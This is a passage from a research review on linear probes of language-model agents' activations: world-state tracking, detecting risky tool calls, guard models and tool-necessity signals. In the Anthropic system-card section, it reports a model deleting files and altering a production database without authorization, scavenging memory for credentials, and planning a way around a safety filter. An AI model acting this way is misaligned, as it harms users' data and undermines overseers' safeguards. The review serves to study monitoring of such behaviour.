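The researchers first labeled the agent's steps as successes or failures. From each step, they sampled several continuations and averaged the final rewards. They then assigned labels using conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new value with a reference set. A step counted as a success if its average reward was typical of successful steps and unusual among failing ones, and as a failure in the opposite case. This keeps the error rate for each label below 10%, assuming new steps come from the same distribution as the reference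 set. Steps that fit both groups or neither got no label, so the labeled data excludes the hardest cases.

A separate linear probe for each layer and step then predicted the labels from the activations. In ScienceWorld, accuracy was between 83% and 100% on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks it was mostly between 73% and 100%, with one result of 50%. In ALFWorld it ranged from 60% to 95%. The researchers attribute the lower figures to ALFWorld's rewards, which come only at the end of a task, whereas ScienceWorld rewards sub-goals.

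The accuracies reported for ALFWorld are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per step. With 20 cases, a score of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

Probe accuracy on ALFWorld fell from 95% at step 2, when the agent had barely started, to between 60% and 75% at step 4. This is also odd, because a probe that tracked the agent's progress should improve as evidence builds up. The early probes may be detecting the type of chore, since a fine-tuned agent may reliably succeed at some types and fail at others. That would still be useful for predicting failures, but it wouldn't show that the agent detects its own mistakes. Steering the ScienceWorld agent towards the "success" direction at step 3 improved its accuracy by only 1.1%.

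Like the grid and container studies, this one relies on a simulator for the true states that researchers need to label their examples. Researchers also need access to the model's activations, so those outside the developer can study only open-weight models. Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, is far weaker than the models behind current commercial agents, so the results may not apply to them.

### Stated facts and inferred facts

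Hidden states contain only information from the prompt or from training, so a probe can show at most that the network has made some of that information easy to read.

A network needs very little computation to encode a stated fact. If the log contains the line "environment: staging", a probe for "test copy" may simply detect the word "staging", as a text search would. But if the log also shows that an environment variable overrides the configuration file and points to a production server, the network has to combine the two lines and give priority to the second to encode "live". If a simple probe can read "live" from the activations, but the same kind of probe can't work it out from the text, the network must have combined the lines itself. Decoding an inferred fact is therefore stronger evidence of a world model than decoding a stated one.

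The prompt in the grid experiments described every cell, so a short program could have copied the map from it without error. The agent's distance from the goal is a better test because the model has to work it out. Probes estimated this distance with an average error of about three steps. Arghal and colleagues also tried a version that hid most of the grid until the agent came close enough to see it. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, made similar errors but didn't hit walls. The researchers dropped this version, so their maps don't cover agents that have to infer what they can't see.

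A text baseline is a simple check on whether a probe adds anything to what the transcript's text can predict. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) includes one for an agent built on Qwen3-8B, in a task where the state of several locks depends on the history of commands. Linear probes on the activations had a mean balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each possible answer) of 0.79. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the transcript scored 0.77, a difference within the margin of error. A program that replayed the commands in order recovered every lock's state exactly. Without these two comparisons, the probes' score would look like decent evidence that the agent tracks the locks' state.

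Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, provide better evidence for inferred facts. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B on games with hidden information, such as a form of poker in which a player must infer the opponents' cards from their bets. Linear probes predicted the hidden facts better than guessing or always choosing the most common answer.

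In the repeated two-player games, the same kind of linear predictor, trained directly on the numbers stated in the prompt, came close to the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent had chosen each action. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by being the only one to switch). Both require a non-linear calculation, so the model's layers must have done part of that calculation. This doesn't prove that the model deliberately calculates equilibria, since a large network can make many functions of its input easier to read as a side effect.

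The inferred information also became less accurate as the number of inference steps grew, and it was weighted too heavily toward the first and most recent rounds. An agent with the same bias could lose track of a warning in the middle of a long log.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests for something close to the belief bₜ from section 1. Off-the-shelf models read long sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states, and linear probes recovered from their activations the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. A model might encode only its prediction of the next symbol, so the study checks whether the activations contain anything more. For one process, the beliefs and the predictions are linearly equivalent, and the probes correctly found nothing extra. The probes used positions at least 15,000 tokens into a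 sequence. By then the model had seen a great deal of evidence about a process that never changed, whereas an agent often has only a few lines of evidence about which server it is on.

### Links that models join only when asked

A model that can infer a fact from a text may not do so while reading it. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) gave 11 open-weight models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and tested them on relations the text left unstated. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, even when the names were random strings of letters.

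To find out how the models stored these relations, the researchers transplanted activations between prompts. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". The models then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter. If they had stored "has mother Daisy" as an attribute of Eve, they should have named Daisy as her mother. Eve took Beth's place in the family, which suggests that the models represent the roles separately from the names attached to them.

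A second experiment tested when the models combine relations. It used two prompts ending with "Beth has daughter Carol". One began with "Alice has daughter Beth", which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter, and the other with "Alice has mother Beth", which makes her Alice's sister. The researchers replaced the first prompt's activations for the shared ending with those from the second. If the models had worked out Carol's relation to Alice while reading, they should then have treated her as a sister, but they mostly still treated her as a granddaughter. So they seem to store individual links and join them when a question requires it, although some results suggested the opposite, especially for family trees.

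Editing the stored information can also make a model's answers contradict each other. Qin and colleagues changed the entries that connect Alice's place in the family to her name, so that her place led to "Daisy" instead. The models then named Daisy as Beth's mother, but still named Beth as Alice's daughter.

These were short question-and-answer tasks without tools or actions, so the findings may not hold for agents, which can also combine facts in their chain of thought. An agent working on the database might read that deleting a customer deletes the customer's orders, and later that deleting an order deletes its invoices. If the findings do hold, the agent's activations could contain both rules but not the conclusion that deleting the customer also deletes the invoices. A probe for that conclusion would then find nothing just before the deletion, even though the model would answer correctly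 if asked.

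## Readouts of risk: whether activations distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones

An agent could track its environment accurately and still have no information about which actions would do damage. Several research groups have therefore trained probes to separate dangerous actions from safe ones, and most report high scores. These scores are hard to compare because the groups define risk differently, and some are barely better than a classifier could achieve without the activations.

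### One command in four situations

Take the command that deletes customer records more than seven years old. The tool call is identical in every row of this table.

| Situation | Type of risk | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The employee orders the deletion on a disposable test copy | None | |
| The employee writes that he has been fired and wants to hurt the company | Harmful content in the request | The words of the request |
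| The employee orders a routine clean-up, but the database is live, has no backup, and will delete the invoices too | Harmful consequence of the action | The state of the database and the effects of the command |
| The employee only asked how many old records there are; a backup exists and nobody needs the records | Wrong only in context | A comparison of the command with the instruction |

An action can be risky in several of these ways at once. A filter for harmful language would catch only the saboteur, and a monitor that rates every delete command as high risk would give all four situations the same score. Activations can distinguish the four only if they encode the state of the database and what the employee authorized, as well as what the command does in general.

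### Harmful requests and refusals

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests might only detect that a refusal is coming. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether they will refuse it.

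They read the activations at the last token of the user's request, and again at the last token of the fixed marker that follows it, just before the reply. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (μ₁) and for harmless requests that it accepted (μ₂). They then scored other requests with

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where h is the activation vector and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

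At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused mostly scored as harmless. At the end of the marker the pattern reversed, so the activations there followed the model's decision. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests with the marker but only 59% without it.

Steering experiments support the distinction. Zhao and colleagues used the difference between the two averages at the end of the request as a harmfulness direction, and the corresponding difference at the end of the marker as a refusal direction. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while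 steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

The harmless requests that the models refused came from a test set of innocent prompts that tend to trigger refusals, often because they contain a word like "kill". Averaged over all layers, the score correctly classified between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the model, so the harmfulness signal doesn't just reflect alarming words. The score did less well on harmful requests that the models accepted, catching 94% in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. In the two newer models, over 40% of the harmful requests they accepted also looked harmless in the activations, though a better threshold than zero might catch more.

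These results concern the wording of requests. They matter for agents mainly as a warning about building probes, because a probe trained on tool calls that a model either refused or carried out could easily measure refusal instead of danger.

### Two probes on recorded tool calls

*Beyond the Black Box*, by two researchers at the bank Barclays, studies actions rather than requests. Its probes read the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step of recorded multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA dataset. One probe predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts how risky the next tool call is.

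For each step, the researchers gave the model everything in the record up to that point and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. They passed the averages through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The probes are logistic classifiers on 200 to 2,000 of these features. Using features makes the probes easier to inspect, because a researcher can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

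The tool-need probe was right on 71.4% of held-out steps for Gemma, compared with 75% for GPT-OSS (section 1). About half the steps needed a tool, so guessing would score about 50%. In one conversation about company finances, the probe's estimated probability that a tool was needed fell from 0.88, when the user asked for Tesla's income statement, to 0.20 at the next step. The topic hadn't changed, so the probe must have picked up something other than the topic. The label only records whether the reference solution used a tool at that step, which may differ from whether the probed model needed one.

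When GPT-OSS worked through the held-out tasks itself, it skipped the tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75% of these omissions, close to the 74% it flagged among all steps that needed a tool. The signal therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the model goes on to make the call. Setting the ten most important features to zero reversed the probe's prediction at four of ten steps for GPT-OSS. As the paper acknowledges, this tests only whether the probe depends on those features, not whether the model does.

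For the risk probe, the researchers sorted tools into three tiers using keywords:

- Low risk covers 920 tools that only read or look things up.
- Medium risk covers 27 tools that write or create something of limited scope, such as a file or an image.
- High risk covers 21 tools that handle logins, send messages or execute commands, such as "modifypassword", "sendemail" and "deleteaccount".

The headline accuracies are 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma. But nearly all the steps were low-risk, and the counts in the paper allow a comparison with a "probe" that always answers "low":

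| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps tested | 987 | 1,004 |
| Steps that were low-risk | 876 | 870 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| Low-risk steps identified | 93% | 93% |
| Medium-risk steps identified | 57% | 47% |
| High-risk steps identified | 71% | 69% |
| Medium-risk steps marked as low | 38% | 49% |

The probe gets only 15 more steps right than a baseline that always answers "low" for GPT-OSS, and 19 more for Gemma. This comparison understates the probe's performance, because the baseline never finds a dangerous step. Balanced accuracy, which weights the three tiers equally, is 74% for GPT-OSS and 69% for Gemma, against 33% for the baseline. So the activations carry information about the tiers, though the headline figures are almost no evidence of it.

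Poor detection of medium-risk steps matters because this is the level at which an agent moves from reading things to changing them. A monitor that intervened only at medium risk or above would miss 16 of the 42 medium-risk steps for GPT-OSS and 22 of 45 for Gemma. These estimates are rough because there are so few examples (for GPT-OSS, the true detection rate could be from about 42% to 71%). Probes on the original activations, without the sparse autoencoder, did better overall, at 94.0% and 96.3%, but the GPT-OSS probe still marked 20 of 51 medium-risk steps as low risk.

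The medium tier also helps test whether the probe detects consequences or just topics. High-risk tools share a vocabulary of passwords, accounts and messages, while tools that write files or generate images have much less in common. A probe that detected topics would do well on the high tier and badly on the medium one, as this probe does. The five top features listed for Gemma all concern passwords, logins or accounts. The paper presents this as a sign that the probe detects cues about consequences in the surrounding context. But the probe seems at least as likely to be detecting conversations about passwords, because the labels put password tools in the high tier.

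The labels also don't depend on what a tool acts on. Deleting an account is labeled high-risk whether the account is real or a dummy, and overwriting a file is labeled medium-risk even if it is the only copy. Even a perfect score on these labels would therefore not show that the activations distinguish a live database from a test copy.

### Harmless words, dangerous combinations

A better test of the keyword explanation uses dangerous actions described only in harmless words. For example, "fork" and "microwave" are harmless words, but putting a metal fork in a microwave can start a fire. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of danger in the activations of models that could plan tasks for household robots.

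The study started with 600 instructions from an existing benchmark. Half were safe, 113 were obviously dangerous, and 187 were dangerous only because of their physical effects. Linear probes on four Qwen2.5 models classified 86.2% to 87.7% of the instructions correctly, compared with 79.8% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. That classifier caught 70.1% of the physical dangers, while the probe on the smallest model caught 81.3%. Most of the probes' accuracy on this benchmark was therefore possible without any knowledge of physics.

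Probes trained only on safe instructions and openly dangerous ones caught 20% to 33% of the physical dangers. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of danger correspond to separate directions. In the smallest model, the directions were 76° apart, while random divisions of the same dangerous instructions produced angles of about 60°. However, the researchers had sorted the dangerous instructions with a list of 25 keywords, including "drop" and "break". Some of the extra separation may just reflect the presence of those words, and the comparison with random divisions can't rule this out.

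Their second dataset removes this shortcut. It combines 48 objects with 38 places where a robot might put them, and an instruction is dangerous only if a property of the object and a property of the place together cause harm. Nearly every word is about equally common in safe and dangerous instructions. On 10,000 of these instructions, the word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.497. A probe on the model's input embeddings, before any layer had combined the words, had an AUROC of 0.500, while a probe at layer 25 of the smallest model reached 0.905.

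That score is still misleading, because the dataset contains only 650 object–place pairs, each repeated in different phrasings. A probe can learn the answer for each pair from one phrasing and apply it to the others. To measure this, Wang and colleagues reassigned the "safe" and "dangerous" labels among the pairs without regard to physics. The probe still scored 0.735. They then tested it only on pairs absent from its training data, where it scored 0.718 with the true labels and 0.398 with the reassigned ones.

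The second figure is below 0.5 because of the balancing. If a fork appears in equal numbers of safe and dangerous pairs, removing one dangerous pair for testing leaves more safe pairs than dangerous ones for training, so a classifier that learns from the word "fork" will tend to label the removed pair "safe". The gap between 0.718 and 0.398 is the best evidence among these studies that activations contain information about consequences that individual words don't provide. However, the researchers chose layer 25 using all the pairs, including those they later held out.

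The probe distinguishes dangerous instructions from safe ones, but only weakly. On a fixed sample of 2,000 sentences, it missed 31% of the dangerous instructions and flagged 35% of the safe ones, a false-alarm rate that would be a serious problem wherever dangerous actions are rare. The same models did worse when they had to judge the instructions in words. The probe's only input is the instruction, so it can detect dangers the model learned about in training, such as putting a fork in a microwave, but not dangers that an agent would have to find in its log.

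### Identical messages, different tool descriptions

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, study actions that are wrong only in context. In their example, a user authorizes an agent to review an invoice, and the agent pays it. The vendor and the amount are correct and no message looks harmful, but nobody approved the payment. Jiao and Anderson call this unsafe tool use, in contrast to harmful content. The category includes actions taken without permission, actions that follow instructions planted by an attacker, and actions that don't fit the tool.

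Companies often screen for harm with a guard model, a separate language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. To test whether guards detect unsafe tool use, Jiao and Anderson used 180 pairs of transcripts that differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with the user's credentials. The safe description identifies one input as the username and the other as the password. The unsafe description lists them only as "u" and "p", so nothing shows which one should receive the password.

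A guard scoring at random would give the unsafe transcript in a pair the higher risk score 50% of the time. Three open guards did so at or below that rate. On 258 other pairs, in which the agent's own words were harmful in one version and safe in the other, the same guards did so more than 70% of the time.

The guards' activations nevertheless differed between unsafe and safe transcripts. At each layer, the researchers averaged this difference and used it as a direction for ranking the transcripts in held-out pairs. The ranking was correct for up to 94% of the tool-description pairs with the guards' activations, and up to 98% with those of general-purpose models. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the last one, from which a guard generates its label.

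As a control, the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. The direction ranked the edited transcript as less safe only 54% of the time, close to chance, so it doesn't just detect bad documentation. The activations must connect the edit to the tool in use, which a keyword search could not do. It is less clear that they represent danger, because a direction that meant "the tool in use is poorly described" would also pass all these tests. The researchers did not rerun the transcripts to see whether the worse description led to any harm.

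The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular in most layers of the two general-purpose models. Two noisy estimates would also look perpendicular, so Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each type of harm in half and compared the directions from the two halves. Their cosine similarity reached 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in the other, which rules out noise as the explanation.

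Because the two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, the researchers repeated the comparison within a single benchmark, after removing whatever separated all unsafe transcripts from safe ones. Probes for each type of harm had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own type and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The low scores are probably partly a by-product of the method, since removing the shared difference tends to leave the two types of harm differing from safe transcripts in opposite directions. But if both types had originally differed from safe transcripts in the same way, the probes would have scored close to 0.5 on their own type too.

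Their full system, TACIT, trains a readout on labelled transcripts from six benchmarks and leaves the underlying model unchanged. They report macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. They also fine-tuned the same models on the same data:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Readout combining several layers | 86.2 | 85.4 |
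| Full fine-tuning | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Several-layer readout on the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 87.0 |

The best existing guard scored 62.3, or 65.5 with a threshold adjusted for each benchmark. The linear probe on Qwen3-4B has 5,121 parameters and took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning. Its score is within about four points of fine-tuning, which suggests that the network already contained most of the useful information.

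TACIT, however, reads the activations of a model processing the finished transcript, not those of the agent that acted. In one benchmark, the transcripts came from agents built on other models, such as GPT-4o. TACIT's scores therefore show that a network can detect a bad action when reading about it afterwards, but not whether the acting agent's activations contained the same information before the tool call.

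### Scores on unfamiliar datasets

Benchmarks differ in format, subject and typical phrasing, and a probe may learn to detect these differences as well as risk. The obvious test is to run the probe on a benchmark that was not used to train it.

*Beyond the Black Box* tested its probes for predicting whether a step needs a tool on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. The probe for GPT-OSS matched the correct label at 87.7% of steps, and the probe for Gemma at 77.7%. The paper describes the GPT-OSS result as useful transfer, but its figures for how often the models missed or overused tools imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool. Always answering "tool needed" would therefore score about as well as the GPT-OSS probe and well above the Gemma probe.

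The risk probes matched the correct tier at only 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one five-step episode about share trading, the GPT-OSS probe rated every step as high-risk, including two that only looked up an order and an account. We would expect this from a probe that reacts to mentions of accounts. The researchers used rough rules to fit the new tools into their old tiers, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels.

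Jiao and Anderson held out each of their six benchmarks in turn. The table gives the macro-F1 of the linear probe on Qwen3-4B. Random guessing would score about 50, or somewhat less when one class is rare.

| Benchmark | Included in training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 |
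| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 62.6 |

The mean falls by 18 points, and on TraceSafe, the source of the tool-description pairs, the probe does worse than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the held-out mean was 58.3, below the 61.1 of the best guard on the same transcripts. The readout that combined several layers did slightly better, at 65.7 and 63.5. Dataset style is only part of the explanation, because each benchmark has its own policy on what counts as unsafe, and a probe can't be expected to apply a policy it wasn't trained on. Either way, the high scores show how well a probe can learn a particular benchmark's standards, but they are poor evidence of a general danger signal that would work on a company's own database.

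### Actions that cannot be undone

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a model's activations encode that an action is irreversible. Such a test would need pairs of transcripts with the same deletion, where an earlier line shows that the latest backup succeeded in one transcript and failed in the other.

The studies above don't fill the gap, because their categories combine irreversible actions with other kinds. *Beyond the Black Box* puts deleting an account and sending an email in the same high-risk tier. Jiao and Anderson class destructive and irreversible operations as unsafe tool use, but at most 113 of their 3,996 unsafe transcripts have a label of that kind, so a probe could miss all of them and still score well.

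The closest evidence is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing that the AI company Anthropic published in April 2026. Anthropic's researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had taken destructive actions without proper authorization, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question. They measured activations on the steps just before these actions in an earlier version of the model, where the problem was worse.

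In sessions where the model acted destructively, its activations leaned more towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", and less towards negative emotions and traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", than in similar sessions that ended harmlessly. Steering the model by adding the positive emotion directions made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding the negative and cautious directions had the opposite effects.

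This signal is useful for predicting destructive actions, but it isn't a readout of irreversibility. In the harmless sessions, the model's next step was to stop and think, so the comparison confounds whether an action is destructive with whether the model acts at all. The same signal might precede any hasty action, including one the agent could easily reverse.

Anthropic also describes a feature that its researchers labelled "point of no return". The model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer by accident. The feature became active when the model noted that it now had the data. An activation verbalizer, a tool that turns activations into a written description and can be wrong, produced "I cannot undo seeing this information". This suggests that the model can represent something as irreversible.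 But the evidence is a single transcript from an earlier version of the model, and the feature became active only after the event, whereas an agent about to delete a database needs the information beforehand.

There is more evidence about whether activations mark an action as forbidden or unsafe. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it had not been given. Features linked to extracting secrets were active, and the verbalizer's descriptions included the word "risky". Anthropic concluded that the activations indicated the action might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that they represented it as wrong.

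In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active although the text mentioned none of these, which suggests the features weren't just responding to keywords. But the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate. The activations seem to have encoded that the model was getting around a check, but not that it should not do so.

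Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for two later models makes a stronger claim. Its summary says that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. Transgressive actions break rules or exceed permission, so the claim, even if correct, does not show whether the activations also encode that the damage would be permanent.

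## Readouts of what needs checking: tool necessity and the limits of the model's own knowledge

An agent can make a dangerous deletion safer by checking the facts first, but only if something in its activations marks which facts are missing or doubtful. Most researchers have studied the narrower question of whether a model needs a tool to answer correctly, which is easier to label. *Beyond the Black Box* used the same tool-need labels for every model. Two studies from May 2026 instead base the labels on what each model can do without tools. Both conclude that a model's activations contain information about whether it needs a tool, but that the model fails to use this information.

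### The same sum for different models

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, from 21 + 59 to long chains of operations, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the sampling. A tool counted as necessary for a model on a given question unless all ten answers were right.

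By this standard, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B needed one for 52%. A single set of labels for both models would therefore be wrong for one model or the other on more than a third of the problems.

The standard is strict. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so two equally hard problems can easily get opposite labels. The share of arithmetic problems labelled as needing a tool, averaged over the models, rose from 26% with five attempts to 35% with fifteen. Cheng and colleagues reasonably want a conservative standard because users need reliable answers, but it makes the "necessary" label depend partly on the number of attempts.

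The researchers then gave each model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. These are the arithmetic results:

| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Called it when needed | Called it when not needed | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
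| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often for sums it could do alone than for sums it couldn't. Across all four models and both datasets, the Matthews correlation between needing a tool and calling it ran from −0.07 to 0.23, so calls were at most weakly related to need. The overall error rate combines needless calls, which waste a little time, with missing calls, which risk a wrong answer. Over 90% of Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on arithmetic were needless calls, while most of the Llama models' errors were missing calls.

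### Separate probes for the need and the call

Cheng and colleagues trained two linear probes at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. One predicted whether the model needed the tool, and the other whether it would call the tool. They tested both on a held-out 30% of the questions.

On arithmetic, the necessity probe had an MCC above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers in most models. On TruthfulQA it reached that level in far fewer places, mainly near the last token in the middle-to-late layers of the Llama models. The action probe reached it over broad regions on both datasets. The researchers repeated the measurement on Llama-3.1-70B, using all 80 layers and the last five tokens, and counted the positions where each probe's MCC was at least 0.4:

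| Probe | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model needs the tool | 86% | 40% |
| Whether the model will call the tool | 99% | 90% |

They suggest that the need for a tool is easier to read out on arithmetic because a long expression with big numbers looks different from a short one, while a question about an obscure fact may look just like a question about a famous one. If so, much of the arithmetic result could come from the probe detecting the length of the expression. Comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the number of digits and operators would help test this.

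Cheng and colleagues located the errors by treating the necessity probe's output at the last token and final layer as the model's recognition of whether it needed a tool. An error arose before this point if the probe was wrong, or after it if the probe was right but the model did something else. Errors of the second kind were by far the largest group, and they were common even when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1. At the same position, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of −0.018 and 0.026 in the 70B model. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

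The size of the gap depends a lot on what counts as knowing. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, so its output is their best estimate of the need from the activations, and the model may not use that information. They also asked the models directly whether a tool was necessary. The yes-or-no answers on arithmetic had an MCC of only 0.07 to 0.23 with the actual need, and the models then went against their own answers in just 2% to 20% of cases. By that measure, most of the failure is in recognizing whether a tool is needed. Cheng and colleagues object that asking the question changes the behaviour, since it altered the tool decision on 18% to 49% of arithmetic problems. They also object that a model tends to stay consistent with an answer it has just written. These objections are fair, but they don't make the probe a better measure of what the model recognizes.

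The perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. When a model's tool calls correlate only weakly with its need for tools, we should not expect a direction that predicts calls to closely resemble one that predicts need. The perpendicularity may reflect only that weak correlation.

Steering along the action direction reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of error. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the necessity direction because they argued that no output faithfully shows what a model recognizes. But counting tool calls after steering along it would test whether the decision depends on the necessity signal at all, which is the main question the experiment leaves open.

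They did use the necessity probe to control the model from outside. When the probe predicted that a tool was needed, their software forced the model to begin a tool call, and otherwise it blocked the call. The action then always matches the probe's prediction, so the remaining errors are the probe's. The last column, calculated from the counts for the full datasets, shows what would happen if the model never called a tool.

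| Model and dataset | Wrong decisions, uncontrolled | Probe in control | Never calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The largest improvement in the table is for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, but taking the calculator away would achieve most of the same reduction. The result for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic is much more impressive because no fixed rule comes close to matching it.

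### A sentence that changes tool use

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks in which a model might need a tool to compute something, find a fact or follow a long procedure. Each type has easy, medium and hard versions. The hard factual questions concern invented people and events, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training.

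A task counts as needing a tool if the model fails it in a single attempt without tools. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any text. After training on 900 tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 others across six models, from Qwen3-1.7B to Llama-3.3-70B. Within a single difficulty level the scores were still between 0.83 and 0.96, so the probe does more than sort easy tasks from hard ones. It could still be learning which of the 15 types of task the model tends to fail.

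A probe trained on three of the five task types in a category controlled tool use about as well as the full probe. But on six public question-answering benchmarks, the original probe's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80 without retraining, so the signal only partly carries over to new material.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's reply. If the probe predicted that no tool was needed, the software inserted "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it inserted a sentence saying that the model needed a tool. The model continued from that sentence but could still do the opposite of what it said. This method differs from the usual form of steering because it changes the text rather than the activations.

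On average across the six models, the sentence cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The results for three of them show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 88.2% | 88.3% | 2,709 | 2,128 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 2,118 | 1,309 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 79.5% | 69.7% | 3,708 | 2,381 |

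Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by nearly ten points, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 83.1% to 88.3%. The 70B model's accuracy and number of tool calls hardly changed whether the researchers set the probe to recommend tools often or rarely, so its gain probably came from having an opening sentence at all rather than from its content. Excluding this model, the average loss would be about three points. When the researchers forced the 70B model to follow the probe by fixing the format of its reply, its accuracy fell to between 34% and 79%, depending on the threshold.

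The method still compares well with the alternatives. On hard tasks, telling the models that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.35 per task but lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, while the sentence chosen by the probe reduced calls by 0.24 and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B was 90.4% accurate when the probe chose the sentence and 87.1% accurate when the choice was based on the model's own estimate of whether it could solve the task. Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 examples of the right choice did not reduce its calls.

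The savings on public benchmarks are less clear. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, the method cut searches from 802 to 404, and accuracy was slightly higher. But telling the model in the prompt that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 367 with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the original searches were repeats that almost any firm instruction would prevent.

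### Whether the two studies agree

The two definitions differ most on problems that a model usually solves. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, Sun and colleagues label the tool necessary in 5% of cases and Cheng and colleagues in 40%. At a 70% success rate, the figures are 30% and 97%. One study reports AUROC for a probe on all layers and the other reports MCC at single positions, so the scores don't show which study found the stronger signal.

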